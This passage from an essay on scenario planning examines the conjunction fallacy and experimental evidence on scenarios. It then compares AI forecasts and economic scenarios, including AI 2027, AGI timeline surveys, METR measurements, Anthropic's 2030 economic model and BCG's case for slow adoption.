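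Forecasting has its own weakness, because precise questions are often not the important ones. Forecasters use a *clairvoyance test*, which accepts a question only if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The question of whether China will threaten American interests over the coming decades also fails, although officials want to know the answer. So does the question of whether AI will concentrate power in a few hands, unless someone defines how much power and how few hands.

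### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Forecasters have a further complaint about scenarios, which concerns the arithmetic of stories. The ferry company's "Suburb" story has five main steps, from remote workers buying houses on the island to commuters abandoning the boats for the new bridge. Suppose that each step has an 80 percent chance, provided all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the story is still on track after each step is then 80, 64, 51, 41 and finally 33 percent:

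0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Suppose a scenario leads to a new bridge in five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Each step is likely, but the whole scenario has only about a 33 percent chance. A sixth step at the same odds would lower that to 26 percent. The bridge itself is more likely than the scenario, because it could also be built for other reasons, such as a minister wanting votes.

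Readers rarely do this multiplication, and added detail often makes a story more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used the term *conjunction fallacy* for the error of judging two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, even though that is impossible.

In July 1982 they tested it on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many of them users of scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the pull of extreme answers) were 0.14 percent for the suspension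 alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. In a similar pair of questions about a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, the average estimates were 0.22 percent when the question gave no cause and 0.36 percent when it also mentioned a dramatic rise in prices.

Because no forecaster saw both versions, the result has a more charitable explanation. Some in the first group may not have thought of Poland, and the longer question told the second group about a real danger. That would be a failure of imagination, which scenario planners say they cure. But it cannot explain another of the experiments, in which 115 students saw, side by side, two statements about a man picked at random from a health survey. Fifty-eight percent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack.

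The opposite error, which matters as much for risk, is to dismiss an outcome because each way it could happen is unlikely. Suppose a serious accident on the ferry could come from a fire, a collision, a grounding, a storm or a failed door, each with an independent 10 percent chance over the ship's thirty years. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A single story about a fire would cover about a quarter of that risk. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging odds from scenarios leads people to overestimate a plan's chance of success and underestimate its chance of failure, because success follows a chain of likely steps while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. In EY's "Constraint", AI systems fail in trading, financial reporting and medicine. A reader could find each of those failures far-fetched and still be wrong to dismiss the prospect of a serious AI failure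 somewhere.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that people should not use them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also found two simple ways to reduce errors. When students estimated what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent wrongly gave the second group the larger share. The error rate fell to 31 percent among students who first estimated the share of men over 55, and to 25 percent when the question was about 100 actual men instead of percentages. A planning team could copy this by imagining 100 possible futures for the island and counting how many still fit the story after each step.

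### What experiments on scenario use have found

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes testing scenario exercises on experts. The book is best known for showing that political experts barely beat random guessing, and that open-minded, self-critical experts ("foxes") forecast better than those who apply one big theory to everything ("hedgehogs"). Consultants promised that scenarios would make people more open-minded, so Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

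The experts' estimates got worse after the exercise, according to *Mind Wide Open*, an economist's summary of the chapter. Beforehand, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. Imagining each path in detail had made it seem likelier, and the experts didn't lower their estimates for the others. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen. The foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities.

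This is the strongest experimental evidence against the method, although it has limits. A facilitator can correct probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Accuracy is harder to judge from two topics. Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts take its break-up more seriously was bound to lower their scores. The same exercise on oil supply in 1972 would probably have raised them. Tetlock also measured the probabilities people attached to scenarios, which planners tell people not to attach.

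Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher and one of the method's best-known advocates, thinks the distortion can be useful. His *Multiple scenario development* (1993) reported four experiments, two on confidence and two on the consistency of beliefs. In the first pair, MBA students estimated figures such as a firm's profit margin and gave a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias, the appeal of a detailed story, to counteract another, overconfidence. But he had no control group, and students who thought about the same question twice might have widened their ranges anyway. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that did have a control group, psychology undergraduates who read scenarios instead became more confident in their long-range forecasts of things like Chicago's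 murder rate.

Two other experiments measured decisions instead of confidence. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced their framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation in which players could succeed only by changing their strategy partway through. Players who had imagined several futures were more willing to switch, mainly because they came to believe in the new strategy. The size of the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. This is close to what Wack wanted from scenarios, but the game was built to reward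 switching, and managers in a real company can also lose money by abandoning a sound strategy too easily.

The most realistic test took place at American transport agencies that wanted advice on roads, ports and railways for the next thirty years. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three one-day workshops with invited experts, including owners of haulage firms and government planners. Before reading any scenario, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of organisations similar in every group. The experts answered again after a morning working with that scenario, and a third time after hearing from all the groups.

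At a port where the experts judged 15 investments, they changed 71 percent of their judgements after the first scenario. The changes mostly followed the scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable, and when the group had found it wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable. The experts changed judgements they had been completely certain of only about half as often. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 0.811 before any scenario to 0.814 after all of them, which matches neither Schoemaker's findings nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

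In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 percent before the workshop to 50 percent afterwards, and the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent.

These workshops show that scenarios change expert opinion about real investments. Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group, because the agencies needed everybody's advice. The experts were also not accountable for what they recommended, and nobody knows yet whether their new opinions were better. Flexibility costs money, and an agency with a collapsing bridge should commit to a plan rather than keep its options open. Reading a single scenario seems to pull people's judgement towards whatever would suit that scenario, which is a warning for executives,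 who often meet AI futures one at a time in a presentation or a news story.

An early field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but strong firms may be able to afford more planning. In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) partly addressed this problem by comparing how well prepared firms were for the future in 2008 with their results in 2015. The better-prepared firms were more profitable and grew more in market value. Performance in 2015 cannot have caused preparation in 2008, but good management could have caused both. The study also measured foresight in general, which includes watching for new technologies and acting on what the firm finds, so it does not show whether scenario planning alone is worth the fee.

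Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but seldom shows which part of the process produces which result. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argues that the need for evidence is pressing, especially since the coronavirus pandemic exposed how badly mainstream tools cope with uncertainty. The experiments so far support the claim that scenarios make people reconsider and can make them more willing to keep their options open, but not that scenarios help people estimate what is likely.

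### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Forecasters wrote some of the best-known scenarios about AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) follows AI from its abilities at the time of writing to systems that automate AI research, after which progress accelerates sharply. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, says it predicted that the race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

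The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group would like to happen instead. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race. Companies and governments make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each country can destroy the other's computing capacity if the other cheats. Nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Both scenarios come with separate forecasts and models. The supplements to *AI 2040* cover economic growth, computing power, ways to verify the agreement, and secret AI projects.

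The authors defend the narrative form with an idea they call *scenario scrutiny*, which is that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. They think most AI policy proposals fail this test because the writer runs into steps that don't work or side effects that nobody mentioned. They compare it to the US military's detailed war games over Taiwan, which it runs despite not knowing how such a war would go. The ferry company's team found the link between population and the bridge in the same way. Because the writer also judges the story, a writer who wants the plan to succeed can skip a hard step without noticing. The test is therefore more convincing when critics of the plan write the story.

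The conjunction problem affects the two scenarios differently. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation and says it is not a best guess about the future, so it isn't refuted by the fact that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to sign such an agreement in 2029. But it does present what follows the agreement as a prediction, and that prediction depends on a long chain of events. If the agreement had a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, it would have about a 57 percent chance of lasting the eleven years to 2040. At 90 percent a year, the chance would be about 31 percent. The plan's value therefore depends heavily on what happens if the agreement breaks down in, say, 2034, which the published story doesn't cover because it describes success. One of the supplements deals with the agreement's decline, and a government considering the plan would need to read it as closely as the story.

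*AI 2027* is a prediction, so its odds matter more. The exact sequence of events in it was always very unlikely, like any sequence that detailed. Its conclusion is much broader, because many different races could end in extinction or a concentration of power. Showing that one episode is implausible therefore does little to weaken that conclusion. Readers may find the episodes gripping, but that is little evidence that the conclusion is true. The Istanbul forecasters suggest how easily people confuse a gripping story with a likely one.

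The dates have moved as well. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year for the key events, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A long tail of possible later dates can put the median after the most likely year. In December 2025 the project published a revised model that put full automation of coding several years later than the model behind the story had. *AI 2040* gives a range of one to ten years for smarter-than-human AI and says it uses definite dates because a concrete story needs them.

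A forecaster can revise an estimate by three years without embarrassment, but a scenario with a year in its title looks refuted when that year passes quietly, even if its reasoning was sound. The models behind such scenarios are uncertain too. Sarma and colleagues examined two older, very influential models of AI progress and found that their results depended heavily on a few uncertain assumptions and that nobody had systematically replicated them. A model can make a scenario look more certain than it is, as PwC's decimal points did for its three futures.

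### Putting odds on signposts

Scoblic and Tetlock propose a compromise in which planners write scenarios without odds and forecasters estimate the odds of the signposts. Each scenario gets a cluster of short-term questions that pass the clairvoyance test.

They applied this to RAND's scenarios for China. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than ten percent in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. No single answer would show whether this scenario was unfolding. But if good forecasters raised their estimates for most of these outcomes at once, the United States would have a reason to rethink its strategy before any of them had happened.

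American intelligence analysts have watched for such signs since the early 1960s, when they listed actions, such as large troop movements, that might come before an attack. But people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere. They also misjudge which events matter. An analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats were often wrong about the historical importance of what they reported. Precise questions, chosen partly because their answers could prove a scenario wrong, make both errors less likely.

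A company can calculate how much a signpost should change its forecast. Suppose the ferry directors think there is a 30 percent chance of a bridge. Test drilling would occur in 90 percent of the futures that end with a bridge and in 10 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 futures, 27 would have both drilling and a bridge, and 7 would have drilling and no bridge. Once drilling starts, the chance of a bridge is therefore 27 out of 34, or 79 percent. A rise in school enrolment might occur in 60 percent of the futures with a bridge and 40 percent of those without one. Seeing that rise would lift the chance only to 39 percent, so the directors shouldn't change their plans because of it.

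The compromise has a weakness. Forecasters can be scored on whether drilling starts, but the 90 and 10 percent figures are judgements about how the signpost relates to the scenario, and people may get them wrong. Two of the questions about China illustrate this. Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China reported growth of 5.2 percent for 2023. Neither result is strong evidence against "Triumphant China", because a rising power could easily have missed both targets. *Future Indices*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports the same trade-off in Foretell, a project that asks a crowd of forecasters short-term questions drawn from larger scenarios about technology and security. Questions precise enough to score are usually too narrow to be the ones policymakers care about.

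Corporate signals could still gain a lot from this treatment. Deloitte tells companies to watch for approval speed becoming the main measure of performance, but two managers could easily disagree about whether that has happened. A company could instead ask whether, by 30 June, the typical supervisor will spend less than thirty seconds approving each piece of an agent's work. Staff could estimate the probability every month, and the company could decide in advance to cap the number of agents per supervisor if the estimate passes 50 percent.

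Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of looking for one best date and optimising around it. A scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences, and has not had enough preparation. Under this rule, probability matters only for ruling out scenarios that are too unlikely to plan for. An executive could use the same test to add a fifth scenario to the four that a two-by-two matrix allows.

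They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the odds would change if somebody acted differently. Suppose a bank's forecasters see a 4 percent chance of a serious accident within a year if each employee supervises ten agents, and a 15 percent chance if each supervises fifty. The bank can compare those 11 percentage points with what the extra supervisors would cost. A single overall estimate of, say, 9 percent would be much less useful. But the bank will choose only one of the two policies, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

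Finally, they recommend triggers for rethinking a plan, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test the first, but the second is harder to verify because people would disagree about what counts as automated, and the companies that build frontier systems have the best data. Different decisions also need different triggers. Employers can adjust their training budgets once they see jobs changing, but security teams have to respond as soon as a dangerous ability exists.

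Signposts are useful only if they appear early enough to act on. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI comes in the late 2020s, there may be little time to watch the evidence and adjust. They recommend that officials prepare for the demanding scenarios now, partly because plans made for hard cases often work in easier ones. For a company, that could mean writing and rehearsing a procedure for shutting down its AI agents before there is any sign that it will need one.

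## How capable AI becomes and how quickly firms use it

Most corporate scenario sets look ahead to 2030 and vary how fast AI improves, how widely firms adopt it, or both. If the most extreme scenarios fall well short of what informed forecasters think possible, a company's plan can succeed in every scenario and still fail in practice.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that a forecast about AI may refer to: what a system can do (capability), how much real work firms give it (deployment), and what then happens to jobs and incomes (social change). For example, an AI system might be able to assess mortgage applications in 2026, a bank might let it do so in 2029, and the number of loan officers might not fall until the 2030s. Two forecasters could give dates ten years apart for "AI in mortgage lending" and both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

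### When forecasters expect AGI

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is now mainly useful as evidence of how quickly expert opinion can change. Its median forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey taken a year before, and Sarma and colleagues add that rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent figures, collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation.

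The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The overall chance is therefore roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The dates are late partly because the system must be affordable and most of the panel must agree that it exists, both of which take time after the ability first exists.

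The institute also asked experts to rate AI's effect on society using a scale by the writer Nate Silver. They gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity. They gave another 35 percent chance that it would reach one of the two levels above that, which Silver reserves for changes comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. The panel's forecasts therefore imply about a one in three chance of transformative AI by 2040.

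Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A company that consults a single expert therefore sees only part of the range of forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster change, and it has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had pushed back its dates for AI that codes on its own to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is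 AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a simple calculation that shows why the dates move so much. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies work twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. A study by METR, the non-profit that tests frontier systems, had measured speeds of only 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, though METR considered these figures too low. Starting from a speed of 1.2 times normal delays the date by about a year. Starting from twice normal speed, but with the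 gain doubling every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, moves the date up to late 2027.

In November the dates jumped forward again after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

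In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast so far. They expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

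The forecast has two weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the chance of an acceleration this large below 4 percent. The surprise is evidence that progress is fast, but it also shows that the model was wrong, and they have not settled on why.

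| Forecast | When made | What it refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, on less demanding criteria | Around 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

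### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did so to a lesser extent, and only the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Developments those executives expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen.

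The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its AI system's solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

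The forecasts for software were also too slow. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, based on how long they would take a human expert. The panel's experts expected the longest horizon at 80 percent success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

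Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding that everyone's forecasts were too slow suits his argument. But he also scored his own, and most of his errors were in the same direction.

The forecasts of economic effects did much better. Most forecasters on the panel expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent. Most also expected no large effect on national output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about 2030. The median respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially but the American economy to grow by only about 2.5 percent a year.

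### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

A model that includes all three stages helps explain the gap between impressive AI and an ordinary economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built one for the Anthropic Institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They describe scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States by 2030 and, like most corporate planners, don't assign them probabilities.

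Korinek and colleagues multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks for which people use it, which gives the share of all work done with AI. For mid-2026 they estimate these shares at 14 percent and 10 percent, so AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of work. They then set how much more productive AI makes that work and how often it replaces the worker instead of helping. Replacement moves income from wages to the owners of machines and software, and it forces displaced workers to look for jobs elsewhere. Unemployment then depends on how quickly other occupations hire them.

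| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Economic growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
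| Labour's share of income (60% before) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The model multiplies capability by use, so the two matter equally. If AI could affect half of all tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only a fifth of those tasks, as in the modest one, it would do 10 percent of the work, less than in the substantial scenario. Anton Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) that AI able to do "amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

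In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). All the extra income goes to owners of capital. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and 21.5 percent fewer of them have jobs than in mid-2026. Wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher because workers there have become relatively scarce.

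The effect on wages depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres, which nobody has measured well. When Korinek and colleagues varied their assumption about this in the extreme scenario, the average wage ranged from 9 percent below its path without AI to 30 percent above it. This may partly explain why wages plummet in the World Economic Forum's most productive future while earnings rise in PwC's. Corporate planners who assume that higher output will raise pay, or that it will lower pay, are guessing how easily capital can grow.

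The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, advances in robotics and catastrophic risks, and it links AI only weakly to research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably the result of AI systems that improve themselves, but in the model AI's contribution to new ideas raises productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030. Growth in that scenario is extreme because Korinek and colleagues assumed from the outset that AI would be very capable and widely used. The 15 percent growth rate is therefore an estimate of what such AI would do to the economy and is not evidence that it will exist by 2030.

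The public's expectations are closest to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed their answers into the model. The median result was an economy 8.6 percent larger than without AI. But 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

### How far the corporate sets reach

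Most corporate scenario sets stop near Anthropic's middle scenario. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that, in the model, American output in 2030 would be about $33.6 trillion a year without AI. Substantial change, the middle scenario, adds $2.8 trillion, and extreme change adds $10.9 trillion. McKinsey's midpoint estimate for the value of agents and robots in 2030 was $2.9 trillion, almost the same as the middle scenario, though McKinsey's "economic value" is not quite the same as output. Korinek and colleagues also note that 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies match their substantial scenario and fall far short of the extreme one.

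Even in PwC's most optimistic scenario, AI makes the world economy about 12 percent larger in 2035, before PwC subtracts the value of obsolete assets. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the American economy is 32 percent larger in 2030.

The World Economic Forum comes closest to the extreme scenario with "Supercharged Progress", in which the world economy grows nearly 10 percent a year. AGI has still not arrived in that scenario, though Lifland and colleagues think it could arrive two years before the Forum's horizon. EY's "Transform" and the Entrepreneurs' Organization's grid do include AGI by 2030, but EY leaves out the mass unemployment that Anthropic's model produces with less capable AI.

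The corporate scenario sets cover the slow end of the forecasts well. PwC's "Turbulent Times", in which AI adds almost nothing, and the Forum's "Stalled Progress" both fit the 2.5 percent growth that Mittal and colleagues' respondents expected. Executives who read several sets together would see most of the range of economic outcomes. A company that used only PwC's or Deloitte's set would miss much of that range, because PwC's fastest future is fairly mild and Deloitte does not vary AI's ability.

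### Why firms may adopt AI slowly

The best defence of the milder scenarios is that AI's abilities are uneven and organisations change slowly. The consultancy BCG makes this case to chief executives. Researchers at the BCG Institute and several universities introduced the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 for AI's pattern of excelling at some tasks and doing badly at others. In software engineering, for example, AI now writes much of the code, but according to BCG it cannot yet take responsibility for the design of a whole system or settle conflicts between people who want different things from that system. Employment of software engineers is still rising.

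BCG lists technical reasons why today's *large language models*, which learn by predicting text, may stay jagged:

- **Data.** Early progress came from training on ever more text, and the supply of good public text written by people is limited.
- **Training by reward.** Much recent progress comes from having a model attempt a task repeatedly and rewarding correct answers. This works where checking is cheap, as in mathematics and code. Nobody can quickly check whether a product launch or a five-year investment was the right decision.
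- **Learning on the job.** Employees absorb a firm's history and habits over months, but today's models generally do not update themselves as they work.
- **Computing power and energy.** More computing power reliably gives a better model, but there may not be enough chips and electricity for a training run that reaches AGI.

BCG cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose members are mostly academics. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

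BCG adds that governments might restrict access to the most capable systems. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, then reversed the order. OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 flagship to only about 20 partners that the government had vetted. The possibility of restrictions is one of BCG's better points, because Lifland and colleagues' dates apply only if nobody slows development.

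Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion about adoption without expecting AI to stall. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. New abilities come first, then products that use them, and then changes in how firms work, which take longest. They saw AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. But they also urged governments to make societies more resilient to the harm AI can do, so executives can't take the essay as a reason to relax.

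A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 showed that an impressive AI tool may help little at work. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20 percent.

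A company that relied on its programmers' impressions would have thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, which supports BCG's claim that AI's uneven ability matters in practice. But those programmers used tools from early 2025, and in METR's later study, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites, AI made programmers slightly faster.

### How the argument holds up against 2026

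The mathematical proofs are consistent with BCG's account of training by reward. BCG would expect the largest gains in mathematics because mathematicians can check a proof. The proofs do not show that AI could decide which product to launch. They do rule out a common reading of jaggedness, that AI handles routine work while hard intellectual problems stay with people, because the Millennium Prize problems are among the hardest there are.

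METR's time horizons test the argument on software, which is BCG's own example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and by 8 May one new model had doubled it. METR can score these tasks, so results on them, like the proofs, show little about open-ended work. But if a manager had decided on 20 April to trust AI only with tasks of up to 1.5 hours, that limit would have been out of date within three weeks.

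BCG's other bottlenecks have not slowed progress so far. Running out of text should mostly affect training on text, and developers have moved on to other methods. Todd names four sources of progress, including reward training and giving models more computing time to answer, and says all four are still working. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is hard to reconcile with a data shortage that matters now. BCG doesn't estimate when computing power or energy would run out, so we can't conclude much about 2030 from that limit. The strongest remaining bottleneck is the lack of learning on the job, because it affects most jobs and none of the mathematical results bear on it.

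BCG's argument has a larger gap in how it defines AGI. BCG counts a system as AGI only if it is a virtuoso at everything people can do with their minds, and it treats anything less as a jagged world in which AI can drive growth "without driving mass unemployment". But in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and does less than a third of the work. People do the rest, so AI is still jagged, yet almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. BCG is probably right that AI will stay jagged for years, but its clients could still face the kind of disruption it associates with AGI.

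### Which assumptions have aged badly and which have held

The least accurate corporate assumption has been that AI would improve gradually. Two of the World Economic Forum's four futures, published in January 2026, have AI improving only incrementally until 2030. EY's "Growth" scenario also assumes no major breakthroughs. By the end of 2026, breakthroughs had happened and progress had sped up on most measures. Progress could still slow down, for example if governments restrict development, so a set of scenarios should keep one such future, but two out of four is hard to justify.

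The assumption that firms would adopt AI slowly has held. Korinek and colleagues report that only 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, and that those firms used it for few tasks. McKinsey's view that the gains depend less on breakthroughs than on how firms redesign work also fits the evidence, because AI capability far exceeded forecasts in 2026 but national output and employment did not respond much.

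However, the calm economic figures are weaker evidence than they look. In Anthropic's model, almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. In 2026, an economy heading for extreme change would look much like one heading for modest change, so a company that waits for unemployment figures will learn late which is happening. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two should show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. Growth in abilities and use is a better early sign than jobs data, and a firm can start with its own figures, such as the share of its tasks that staff now do with AI and how often AI completes them without help.

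Slow adoption also describes some companies much better than others. A bank has to satisfy regulators, rebuild old software and retrain staff before an agent can do much. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model exists, and its researchers already know how to work with it. For example, METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Corporate scenarios that treat slow adoption as a general rule therefore miss the part of the economy where adoption is fastest, and where faster research could change what every other firm has to plan for.

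## When a missing risk counts as an omission

Every set of scenarios leaves out nearly everything that could happen, so a missing risk is not automatically a fault. A risk counts as an *omission* only if the publisher's stated purpose required covering it, and the publisher either left it out or included it without letting it affect the advice.

A missing risk counts as an omission if taking it seriously would change the best advice on the decision that the publisher offers to help with. The ferry company's directors were choosing between one large ship and two small ones. A serious accident would leave a company with one ship unable to sail, so leaving accidents out of the scenarios is an omission. A volcano that buried the harbour would ruin both plans equally, so the directors can leave it out.

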